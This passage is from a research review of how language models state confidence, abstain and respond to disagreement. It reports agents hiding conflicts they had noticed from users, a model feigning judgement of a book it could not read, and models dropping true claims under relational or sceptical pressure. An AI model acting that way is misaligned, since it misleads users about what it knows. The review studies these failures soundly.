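| 70–79% | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, where lower is better. A forecaster who gave every problem 50% would have scored 0.25, and one who gave every problem 10% would have scored about 0.09. Khaitan and colleagues say that the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction as a full proof. For example, it gave 85% to a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid, but it had only reduced the conjecture to two conditions on the signs of certain quantities, which it never proved.

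The AUROC of 0.714 measures how well the forecasts ranked solved problems above unsolved ones. Nine solved and 78 unsolved problems make 702 pairs, and the solved problem had the higher forecast in about 71% of them, with ties counting half. The forecasts were far too high, but they may still have put the problems in a useful order. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Someone with time for only 17 problems would have done better following the model's ranking than choosing at random.

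This ranking is uncertain, partly because five of the nine solutions came from two groups of closely related problems, in which one idea could settle several at once. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for such groups, using a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance (0.5). They also did not show that the model put equal effort into every problem. If it worked harder on the problems it favoured, that alone could have made its forecasts look informative.

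The way the model chose the problems also exaggerates its overconfidence. If its estimates for all open conjectures were right on average but very noisy, those with the highest estimates would include many that it had overrated, and it would solve fewer of them than it predicted. The gap of 51 percentage points therefore doesn't apply to problems that a mathematician picks. But people use models to find promising problems, and this is the relevant test for that use.

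### Forecasts of events, and too little confidence

Forecasts of public events are a fairer test in one respect, because the model doesn't choose the questions. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven model versions predicted football results. Their averaged probabilities roughly matched how often each result occurred, with no consistent bias. The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast. The result they gave the highest probability occurred 50% of the time in the lowest-confidence group of forecasts and 73% of the time in the highest-confidence group.

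Rescaling can improve the calibration of a model's forecasts but not their discrimination. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), the probabilities that Claude Sonnet 4 stated for a set of forecasting questions had a calibration error of 0.104. A standard rescaling, fitted to past results, cut this to 0.034. The AUROC, which measures discrimination, stayed at 0.723, compared with 0.958 for the human baseline.

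Models' stated confidence is less accurate when they have to give a range than when they answer multiple-choice questions. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), 95% confidence ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro forecast quantities with ranges at 80%, 90% and 95% confidence. All three models' ranges were too narrow at every level, and they fell furthest short of the stated confidence at 95%. To give a range, a model has to estimate how far off it could be, without the listed alternatives that a multiple-choice question provides.

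Some forecasts are underconfident. Dan Schwarz of the forecasting company FutureSearch, in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (2026), describes cases in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 discounted its own analysis. One question asked whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent noted that the primary had drawn 1.1 million ballots and that general elections had drawn 1.22 times as many as primaries. It multiplied these to get 1.34 million, but called the ratio unstable and gave a probability of 25%. More than two million people voted. In another case, the agent described how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto and gave this an 8% chance, but the Council did adopt one that way.

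These examples come from an audit of the agent's 130 worst forecasts, so they can't show how common the fault is. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see one in ten of its 10% events happen, and those will be among its worst forecasts. The mismatch between the agent's reasoning and its number is better evidence of the fault. In the New York case, its estimate was only 3% above the threshold, which justified a probability higher than 25%, though not great confidence. By the usual scoring the agent was overconfident, since 25% for high turnout means 75% against it, but it was underconfident in its own argument. One of Schwarz's four cases doesn't fit even that description. The agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value, and it lost about 5%.

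Michael and colleagues provide firmer evidence of underconfidence, because their question sets did not depend on the models' mistakes. Their result also suggests that underconfidence is most likely on easy questions, where a user may waste time checking an answer that was almost certainly right.

### Doubt in the wording

Most users never ask a model for a percentage, so they can judge its confidence only by its wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied the hedges that models add unprompted. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out the person or thing the question was about. For example, a question about the tribe that Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

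The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on 34% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest and got 52% of those answers wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. They mentioned that something was missing or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

The models did not hedge 75.3% of their wrong answers, but this figure means little by itself because they did not hedge 88.9% of their right answers either. Hedges were somewhat informative, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones. But the AUROC was 0.56, close to chance, largely because hedges were rare. In about two thirds of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, neither had a hedge, and these ties pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Even if the models had never hedged a right answer, hedging a quarter of the wrong ones would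 have given an AUROC of only about 0.62.

Some features of the study probably made hedges rarer. The prompt told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", the researchers turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting, and the two raters didn't count words such as "likely" and "generally" as hedges. The raters agreed closely, but both mistakenly marked requests for clarification as wrong answers. The researchers corrected 247 labels after an AI-assisted check. The study included no proprietary models, so it doesn't show how often GPT or Claude models hedge.

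A model that gives good percentages on ConfidenceBench may still choose the wrong words to express its confidence in conversation. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models samples from a known probability distribution and asked them to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Most of the models were small, but one was GPT-5.4. They generally chose the same phrase for the same input, but their phrases did not reliably get stronger as the probability rose. They were even worse at describing how uncertain the estimate itself was. Giving the models the exact figures did not solve the problem, so part of the problem lies in turning numbers into words.

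### Declining to answer

Abstention tests let a model decline to answer instead of asking it to state its confidence as a percentage. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong answers. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of questions right but had a lower hallucination rate, 26%.

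Despite the low rate, Haiku's answers were no more reliable than GPT-5's. By these figures, Haiku answered about 38% of the questions and got 58% of those wrong, while GPT-5 answered about 88% and got 56% of those wrong. Haiku could answer far fewer of the questions correctly, so it must have declined many that it would have got wrong.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) includes a cleaner comparison between two older, small models. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave correct descriptions for 38.8% of the questions. Llama was wrong on 30% and declined the rest, while Gemma was wrong on 59% and almost never declined. Since the two models knew equally much, Llama's abstentions replaced wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Mini each declined about half the questions in the same test. The share of questions a model declines doesn't show whether it was appropriately cautious or withheld answers it knew,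 because that depends on how it would have done on those questions.

Other tests use questions that nobody could answer as they stand. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, is the largest collection described here. According to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), it includes questions that omit a necessary fact, rest on a false premise, have several readings or ask for a subjective judgement. Others have no known answer, or one that has changed since training. Each of its datasets also contains answerable questions, so a model can't do well by declining everything. Knowing when to decline depends more on examining the question than on knowing the limits of one's memory, so a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

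### Whether more reasoning helps

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for reasoning worsens abstention, but they compared only two pairs of models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares six pairs, each with a reasoning model and a version trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning models were worse at declining unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones, by a wider margin than the instruction-only versions. They also wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. This result also fits the incentive account.

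On LifeEval, average stated confidence was within one point of average accuracy for the five reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested, while the six ordinary chat models were overconfident by 14 points. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. But the chat models included older and smaller ones, such as Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 8B, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

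Varying the effort of a single model avoids this problem. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three effort settings, its Brier scores were 0.141 at low, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Raising effort from low to standard helped a little, but raising it further did not. The tests of ranges gave conflicting results. In *QuantSightBench*, more effort generally improved the forecasts but did little for GPT-5.1. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, more effort widened the ranges, but they did not contain the truth significantly more often.

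Reasoning can also make confidence worse. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated their confidence before solving a problem and again afterwards. The second figure was often better, but on logic problems Claude's calibration error rose from 0.34 to 0.47. Its AUROC, which measures how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.77 to 0.70. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Certain short phrases in a model's reasoning contributed to its overconfidence, and suppressing them improved calibration more than normal reasoning did.

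The results are probably mixed because reasoning helps when it includes a real check, such as redoing a sum or recalling facts about life expectancy. Without a check, it produces a longer argument for the same answer, and the length or tone of that argument may raise the model's confidence. None of these experiments directly compares reasoning with and without a check.

### How the method affects the result

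Rewording the request can change the result even when the question is the same. In *QuantSightBench*, models gave narrower and less accurate ranges when the prompt did not name a confidence level. Newer models may be less sensitive to some of these changes in wording. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), models judged whether texts were faithful to their sources. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave verdicts that agreed better with their stated confidence than their predecessors' verdicts did, but a verdict can agree with the stated confidence and still be wrong.

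Researchers also have to decide how to score replies that contain no usable answer. ConfidenceBench counts them as random guesses at 25%. GPT-5 Nano gave such replies to 19% of questions, and most of its refusals on the recall questions cited copyright rather than doubt. Michael and colleagues removed 54 replies in which models wrote "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because their plan had no rule for scoring them. These expressions of doubt might have helped a user, but they did not affect the score.

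Reasoning interferes with token probabilities, which otherwise seem to offer a way around these choices. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the next token is almost certain to be C, however weak the argument was. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence in GPT-4o and two Llama models was calibrated about as well as token probabilities, or slightly better, but they warn that the reasoning biased this comparison.

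Nearly all of these tests score one short answer at a time, so they don't show whether a model can mark the few doubtful claims in a long reply. They also attach no consequences to the model's stated confidence. In Sánchez's finance test, a model that stated 40% confidence had to answer anyway, while an analyst with the same doubt could have asked a colleague or left the figure out of the memo.

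## Experiments that tell a model it may be wrong

Telling a model that it may be wrong usually makes it express more doubt, but there is little evidence that it doubts its wrong answers more than its correct ones. Asking a model to be humble or allowing it to abstain can greatly increase warnings and refusals, but it can also lower accuracy or make the model withhold answers it knows. Philosophical arguments about fallibility have led models to withdraw claims as certain as 2 + 2 = 4.

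### A request for humility

In August 2026, a user claimed to have just finished a chapter of Doctor Fry, a biography of an English headmaster, and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol what it made of the biographer's description of Fry's cricketing abilities. The model could not read the book, which came out in 1977 in a print run of 2,000 copies and had no digital version that the user could find. At its highest reasoning setting, the model found some school cricket records online, called the description "slightly generous" and attributed the exaggeration to the biographer's admiration for Fry. According to the user, who had read the book, almost everything the model said about the description was wrong. The model did not admit at any reasoning setting that it had no access to the book.

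The user then repeated the question and asked the model to exercise epistemic humility and avoid unsubstantiated claims. At one setting, the model admitted that it could not access the text. At the others, it gave much the same answers as before and called its conclusions "cautious" or "tentative".

These words could mislead a reader further, because a tentative judgement of a passage suggests that whoever made it has read the passage. The reader needed to know that the model had not seen the book, and hedging does not convey that. But the user asked one question about one book and tried it on only one family of models, so the result shows that a request for humility can fail in this way, but not how often.

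### Agents that meet conflicting evidence

*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. The experiment tested how agents handle a knowledge conflict, in which a document or search result contradicts what the model has learned, or two sources contradict each other.

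In the controlled tests, the researchers first asked each model factual questions without any documents, once in free form and once as multiple choice, and kept a question only if the two answers agreed. The model then received the question with two passages that gave contradictory answers. In the control version, both passages gave the correct answer.

The other tests used research tasks from three existing benchmarks, GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp. For each model, Sun and colleagues selected conflict questions, where the model gave a wrong answer from memory and stood by it when asked to check. An agent that searches well should find evidence against such an answer. The control questions were those where the model gave a correct answer and stood by it, or had no firm answer. The conflict and control questions are different here, so one set may be harder than the other.

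The researchers scored three behaviours, mostly with GPT-5 as a judge. The Identify score measures whether the agent named a specific contradiction or missing fact while working. An agent scores well if it does this on conflict tasks but not on control tasks. The Solve score is the share of these cases in which the agent then made a new tool call, repeated no earlier call and finished with an answer, right or wrong.

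Escalate measures how often an agent that answers a conflict task wrongly tells the user in its final message about a specific uncertainty, such as two sources giving different dates. A general "I'm not certain" or "I don't know" doesn't count, so an agent that put the same general warning on every answer would score zero.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the clearest case of an agent noticing conflicts without reporting them. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it had an Identify score of 90% on BrowseComp and answered 64 of the 116 conflict questions correctly. It did not tell the user about an unresolved conflict in any of its 52 wrong answers. An agent running on GPT-5 scored zero on all three measures on GAIA, so the judge found no sign that it had noticed the conflicts. It may have noticed some in reasoning that the judge couldn't see, since OpenAI does not reveal its models' full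 reasoning.

Across all combinations of agent and benchmark, agents tended to escalate less often where accuracy was higher. The fitted escalation rate fell from about 38% at low accuracy to under 10% at high accuracy. Because the combinations differ in both agent and task, this trend doesn't show that making an agent more accurate would make it less open about its doubts.

Agents often came across the right answer early. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, they were most likely to first mention the right one in the first tenth of the run. But an agent can mention an answer as one of several candidates without recognising that it contradicts its belief.

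The GPT-5 judge makes some errors. On a sample that included many difficult cases, three human annotators agreed with each other 76% of the time on Identify and 85% on Escalate. The judge agreed with their majority 70% of the time on Identify and 72% on Escalate. Small differences in the Identify and Escalate scores therefore mean little, but a score of zero in 52 wrong answers is hard to explain by judging errors alone.

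### What a humility clause changed

Sun and colleagues then added a clause to each agent's standing instructions and repeated the research tasks. They told the agent to consider, before answering, whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, and to specify which pieces of evidence conflicted. They also told it that expressing uncertainty honestly is not a failure, and that it should mention any remaining uncertainty in its final answer. The agent still had to give an answer.

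The effect was largest on MoNaCo, whose questions require combining information from many documents. The table shows results for four of the five agents, without and with the clause. Accuracy includes partial credit for numerical answers close to the correct one.

| Agent's model | Escalate | Accuracy, conflict questions | Accuracy, control questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% → 60.7% | 30.1% → 23.2% | 50.2% → 37.3% |
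| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% → 60.8% | 8.3% → 3.7% | 14.0% → 7.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% → 44.9% | 26.9% → 25.9% | 42.4% → 29.5% |
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 38.8% → 38.8% | 30.2% → 11.1% | 29.0% → 10.5% |

The rise in escalation shows that GPT-5 and Claude can report specific uncertainties but usually don't unless asked. The result was much better than for the Doctor Fry question, perhaps because the clause said exactly what to look for and where to report it, while a request for "epistemic humility" leaves the model to work that out.

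Less encouragingly, GPT-5's accuracy fell by seven points on the conflict questions and 13 points on the control questions. Chance might account for much of the seven-point fall, because the 95% margin of error for the original score on the conflict questions was about five points either way. The 13-point fall is harder to attribute to chance. The model already knew the answers to the control questions or had no firm belief about them, and the clause apparently led it away from some right answers. The fifth agent, on Qwen3.5-27B, also lost accuracy on both sets.

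When Kalai and colleagues tried a consistency check on SimpleQA, models gave fewer right answers mainly because they abstained. The agents here still had to answer, so a user who trusted the final answer would be misled more often.

Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. GPT-5's Escalate score rose by 28 points on BrowseComp, where its accuracy fell by six points, and by 17 points on GAIA, where its accuracy rose slightly. Claude's Escalate score on BrowseComp rose only from zero to 3.9%, and its accuracy barely changed. Nemotron's score was identical with and without the clause on both MoNaCo and GAIA, which might be a reporting error. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the differences between runs with and without the clause were statistically significant.

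The most important missing figure is how often the agents escalated when they were right. If GPT-5 also reported a conflict in 60% of its right answers, a report would not help the user judge whether to trust an answer, but if the rate were 10%, it would be a valuable warning. The experiment shows that the clause made agents more willing to communicate doubt, but not whether it made their doubt more informative.

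### Permission to say "I don't know"

Many users try a simpler instruction, telling the model it may say it doesn't know. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared this permission with several other instructions on 500 short factual questions. The main results come from 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

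One instruction was the scoring rule with a stated threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed. In this version, wrong answers score zero, and at a threshold of 75%, abstaining scores 75% as much as a right answer. Another instruction was to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

| Instruction added to the question | Abstentions |
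|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Say "I don't know" if you do not know the answer | 55% |
| Reply with only your answer or "I abstain" | 54% |
| Scoring rule, threshold 50% | 24% |
| Scoring rule, threshold 75% | 20% |
| Scoring rule, threshold 90% | 19% |
| Scoring rule and "I abstain" option, threshold 50% | 93% |
| Scoring rule and "I abstain" option, threshold 75% | 91% |
| Scoring rule and "I abstain" option, threshold 90% | 92% |

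Adding one sentence that permitted abstention raised the abstention rate from 4% to 55%. A model that follows the scoring rule should abstain more at a 90% threshold than at a 50% threshold, but these models did not. Without the "I abstain" option, they abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. On average, a model declined to answer 13.5% of the questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one, and no fixed estimate of its chance of being right on a question would justify both decisions.

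The combination of the rule and the option made the models far too cautious. When they had to answer, they got about 47% of the questions right. With both instructions and a threshold of 75%, they were right on 84% of the questions they answered, but they answered only 9%, so their correct answers covered only about 8% of all the questions.

Moon also tried taking the decision of whether to answer away from the model. He made it answer every question, then asked it in a new conversation whether that answer was true, and converted the probability it assigned to "true" into an estimated chance of being right. The system gave the answer only if this estimate exceeded the threshold. The system answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, it scored clearly higher than the models did with the "I abstain" option, but at the higher thresholds the advantage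 was small or uncertain.

The conversion must be fitted on questions with known answers, and it can fail on different questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to questions that included many obscure people and places, the system answered too often. At a threshold of 75%, it scored lower than a system that always abstained.

The small models did not follow the rule even when they were given the probability. In a separate test, Moon showed them their own answer, its probability of being right and the threshold. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But being able to compare the two numbers was not enough to make these models apply the threshold when they had to judge their own answers. Raising it from 50% to 90% increased their abstentions by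 only about three percentage points.

### Warnings about the cost of errors

Another way to tell a model that its errors matter is to state a large penalty for them. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave school mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions to 11 models at or near the frontier at the time. They told the models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, a right answer would earn one point, and "I don't know" would score zero. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, even when the penalty was 100 points. At that penalty, a model that answers every question and is right 90% of the time would lose an average of 9.1 points per question.

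Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked the models how confident they were. Answering improves the expected score only above 91% confidence when the penalty is 10, and above 99% when it is 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of expert questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%. By its own estimates it should usually have abstained at these penalties, yet it almost always answered. Its decisions matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time.

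Wang and colleagues told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, but this made almost no difference. It worked better when the researchers applied the rule themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low to justify risking the penalty for a wrong answer. This raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where always abstaining scores zero. All ten models in this comparison improved but still scored below zero.

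The models' scores stayed below zero because their stated confidence was often far too high. Gemini 3 Flash stated 89% confidence on average, but its calibration error was 0.50. Telling the models about the penalty fixed neither their overconfidence nor their failure to act on the doubts they did report.

Other results suggest that the wording of an instruction matters more than the size of the stakes. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions with the right option removed. Moon reports that an instruction to abstain changed their behaviour more than the size of the penalty for a wrong answer did. But the penalties varied little. A right answer earned four points and a wrong one lost between half a point and two points, so the probability of being right needed to break even rose only from 11% to 33%.

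*I-CALM* (2026) included both stated rewards and norms of humility and truthfulness in the prompt. Moon reports that the models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors, and that an explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama-3-8B stop answering most questions. A prompt of this kind that suits one model may not suit another.

Some models do respond to the stakes. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Moon also cites work by Kumaran and colleagues (2026) in which large models abstained more at higher thresholds, although GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. The type of question may explain part of the difference. SimpleQA questions are about facts that a model may recognise it doesn't know, while a mathematics problem always gives it something to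 work on. The models also differ between these studies, so nobody has isolated the cause.

### Sceptical arguments

Arguments that a model can't know anything challenge its fallibilism more than an instruction does. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) used such arguments in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* to test whether models resist revising some beliefs more than others.

The idea draws partly on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who described background certainties such as "I have hands". Philosophers call them hinge propositions, because inquiry depends on them as a door depends on its hinges. On this view, they help determine what counts as evidence rather than being conclusions from it, so people can't normally doubt them without disrupting everything else they believe.

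W. V. Quine instead described beliefs as a web. Someone can change a belief at the edge, such as where a friend lives, without changing much else, but changing a central belief would require changes throughout the web. Centrality differs from certainty, because a person can be quite sure of a fact that hardly anything else depends on.

Sokol and colleagues chose five claims: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Apollo Moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Only the arithmetic claim is strictly a foundation. The claim about Madrid is the least central, but giving it up would still conflict with maps, textbooks and news reports. For each claim, a researcher asserted something false, such as that the Earth is flat, and the model rejected it. The researcher then argued for up to 20 turns to make the model withdraw its original claim,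 without offering evidence about the claim itself.

The persuader used four types of argument. The epistemic arguments were that the model only repeats patterns in its training data and has no independent way to check them. In relational arguments, the persuader appealed to friendship or trust and made agreement a condition of the relationship. In concession arguments, the persuader took something the model had already admitted, such as a lack of certainty, and demanded that the model apply it to the claim. In meta-argumentative ones, the persuader criticised how the model defended itself instead of answering its points.

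The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Relational pressure was enough to make all eight give in, usually within three to eight turns. In February 2026 the researchers tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Several of these rejected the appeals to friendship and explained what was wrong with the premises, even when the user threatened to end the conversation.

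The newer models were more vulnerable to arguments about knowledge. They typically first conceded that their confidence was only a statistical product of training, then accepted that this applied to particular facts, and finally withdrew the claim under discussion, which in some cases was 2 + 2 = 4. The most resistant models withdrew the claim only after the researcher had described their argumentative habits to them. Sokol and colleagues found at least one way to make each model withdraw a claim.

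### Why the sceptical argument fails

The model is right to concede that it is fallible and that it learned from data, but it is a mistake to infer from this that it should suspend judgement about the claim in question. In the preface paradox, an author expects a book to contain an error and still has good reason to believe each sentence.

If a perfectly calibrated model assigns 99.9% confidence to each of 10,000 claims, about ten of them should be false. The sceptical argument doesn't identify which ten. Lowering the model's confidence in every claim to 50% would make it sound more modest, but would imply that about 5,000 are false and worsen its Brier score from 0.001 to 0.25.

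A sceptic could reply that the errors may have a common cause. If the training data were thoroughly corrupt, thousands of claims might be false together, and the true error rate would be much higher than it seems. This worry is reasonable, but it should lower confidence only slightly. If the model thought there was a 1% chance that its training had left it no better than a coin toss on such questions, its confidence in each claim should fall from 99.9% to about 99.4%. Its confidence should fall to about 50% only if it were nearly certain of such corruption, and the argument gives no evidence of that.

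The argument also applies equally to true and false claims. Anyone can tell a model that it learned 2 + 2 = 4 from data, and can say the same about a wrong date. By Bayes' theorem, an objection that is just as likely whether a claim is true or false should not change confidence in that claim. Evidence that the model often gets this type of question wrong should lower its confidence, because that evidence distinguishes claims of this type from others.

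A belief learned from text can be reliable. Most people also know the capital of Spain from what others have said or written. Such a belief is reliable to the extent that its sources would probably have been different if the fact were different. If the capital were Barcelona, a huge number of people would have written that, and a model trained on their text would probably have learned it instead.

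The sceptic's premises are open to the sceptic's own objection, because a model learned them largely through training too. Training is largely how it knows that it learned from data and what philosophers have said about the limits of knowledge. If learning something through training is a reason to distrust arithmetic, it is at least as good a reason to distrust the sceptic's argument. Arithmetic has far more support than any theory of what language models can know, so a model that can't accept both should give up the theory first.

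A model can therefore admit that it has no complete answer to the sceptic and still keep the claim. Sokol and colleagues remark that no model did this at the point of capitulation. But by their definition, a model that did this would not have capitulated, so their remark is little evidence of how often models do it.

Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models' beliefs depend on "argument all the way down", because the models held their position when they had a rebuttal and gave way when they did not. But fallibilism does not require the special protection from argument that they were looking for, since a fallibilist should listen to arguments. The models' mistake was to give a general argument more weight than all the evidence for the claim. A model that refused to discuss the matter would have passed the test, but it would be stubborn if it treated its false beliefs the same way.

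### Withdrawing a claim or going along with the user

The results show that these failures can happen, but not that they are common. Sokol and colleagues ran each dialogue five times and counted a model as capitulating if it gave way in any run. A model with a 10% chance of giving way in each of five independent runs would do so at least once 41% of the time. The real runs were probably more alike than independent runs would be, because the researchers set the models to produce output that was as repeatable as possible. They don't report how many of the five runs ended in capitulation.

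They also counted both endorsing the false claim and suspending judgement about the true one as capitulation. Admitting uncertainty did not count if the model continued to affirm the true claim. A model that says "the Earth is flat" has made a worse error than one that says it can no longer take a position, though neither had good reason to change its answer. The main results do not separate these two responses, so we can't tell from them whether the newer models mostly suspended judgement.

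It is not entirely clear whether every model faced the same pressure. Sokol and colleagues say in one place that every model went through the same 20 steps, and in another that they adapted their arguments to each model's replies and stopped once it gave way. If they kept adapting their arguments until one worked, the number of turns a model lasted is a poor measure of its resistance.

The study also didn't test any people. Philosophical and psychological accounts suggest that most people would keep believing that 2 + 2 = 4 even if they lost the argument, though some might say whatever would end the conversation. The study didn't include ordinary, unimportant facts for comparison either. Models may sometimes give up arithmetic but still do so much less often than they give up the date of a minor battle.

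Perhaps the best defense of the models is that they were only accommodating the user. Someone who spends 20 turns demanding agreement that the Earth is flat may seem to want a game or a thought experiment. After GPT-4o agreed, it described ships receding across a flat sea and a sun circling overhead like a lamp, which reads like fiction. Sokol and colleagues tried to rule this out by telling the models not to treat the claim as hypothetical and by excluding replies that presented it that way, but they acknowledge that a model could still have been playing along without saying so.

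One way to test whether a model has revised a belief would be to give it a task that depends on that belief, in the same conversation, after it has withdrawn the claim. A model that had withdrawn a claim about arithmetic could add up a bill, and one that had withdrawn the claim that the Earth is round could plan a flight from Santiago to Sydney. If it still added correctly or sent the plane over the southern Pacific, it would be reasoning from the belief it claimed to have abandoned. The withdrawal would then have changed only what the model said, which could still mislead a user who took it seriously.

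## Disagreement that brings no new evidence

Most users who disagree with a model write something like "I don't think that's right", or say that an expert gave a different answer. In several experiments, objections with this little support made models drop correct answers. Models can also hold on to an answer too firmly, and one experiment found both faults in the same model.

### A first answer, then an adviser

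*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. Each question offered two latitudes, and the model picked one. The researchers measured the model's confidence by its token probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy on similar questions.

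The researchers then told the model that another language model, trained on the same data, had also answered the question. They stated this adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%. The adviser did not exist, so they could set its answers. In some trials it agreed with the model, in some it chose the other latitude, and in the rest the researchers withheld its choice. The model could still see its own first answer in half of the trials, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". The model then gave a final answer.

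A language model's only record of its first answer is the text of the conversation, so if that text is hidden, it has to judge the question afresh. This would not work with people, who remember what they said. The researchers still knew the model's original confidence, and they used Bayes' theorem to combine it with the adviser's accuracy and calculate how confident the model should finally be in its first answer. The table shows how far its actual confidence was above or below that figure, on average.

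| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Choice withheld | +0.1 points | +21 points |
| Agrees | +5 points | +9 points |
| Disagrees | −30 points | +9 points |

When the model received no advice and couldn't see its first answer, its confidence was almost exactly right, so asking the question twice did not by itself distort its confidence. Seeing its first answer made the model much too confident, even though the answer contained no new information about the city. Psychologists call this a choice-supportive bias. Seeing the answer also made the model less likely to change it. When the adviser disagreed, the model switched in 85% of trials if its first answer was hidden and in 39% if it was visible.

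The model might have just been copying the visible answer. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes showed it the wrong number as its own first answer. It changed the planted wrong answers in 75% of trials and its real answers in only 9%, so it was still using the question. But the task was easy, and a model is less likely to catch a wrong latitude that it believes.

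### How large the overreaction was

For each trial in which the first answer was hidden, the researchers divided the model's actual change in confidence by the change that Bayes' theorem required. The ratio was 2.58 when the adviser disagreed and 1.095 when it agreed, so the model gave far too much weight to disagreement and about the right weight to agreement.

Both changes are measured in percentage points. In the earlier example, a model's confidence should fall by 10.6 points, from 90% to 79%, when an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. A fall 2.58 times as large is 27 points, which leaves confidence at 63%. Disagreement from two independent advisers of that quality should lower it to about the same level, so the model would be treating one objection almost as two. If the adviser agreed, confidence should rise to 95.5%, and a rise 1.095 times as large would take it to 96%.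 The ratio of 2.58 does not mean that one objection counts as 2.58 objections, which would lower confidence to 50%.

The 63% is only an illustration, since the ratio pools advisers of different accuracy. When an adviser that is always right disagrees, the model's confidence in its answer should fall to zero, so the model cannot overreact. The overreaction must therefore have been worse with less accurate advisers, and the model's choices confirm this.

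| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which switching is justified | Confidence at which the model switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

These figures are again from trials where the first answer was hidden. A model that is 90% confident should keep its answer when the adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, but Gemma would have switched more often than not. At 70% confidence, Gemma would usually have switched even if the adviser was right only half the time.

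The ideal figures assume that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. Two models trained on the same data probably share some mistakes. In the 90% example, the adviser would then be right less often when the model is wrong, so its disagreement would be even weaker evidence against the model's answer.

### How one model can have both faults

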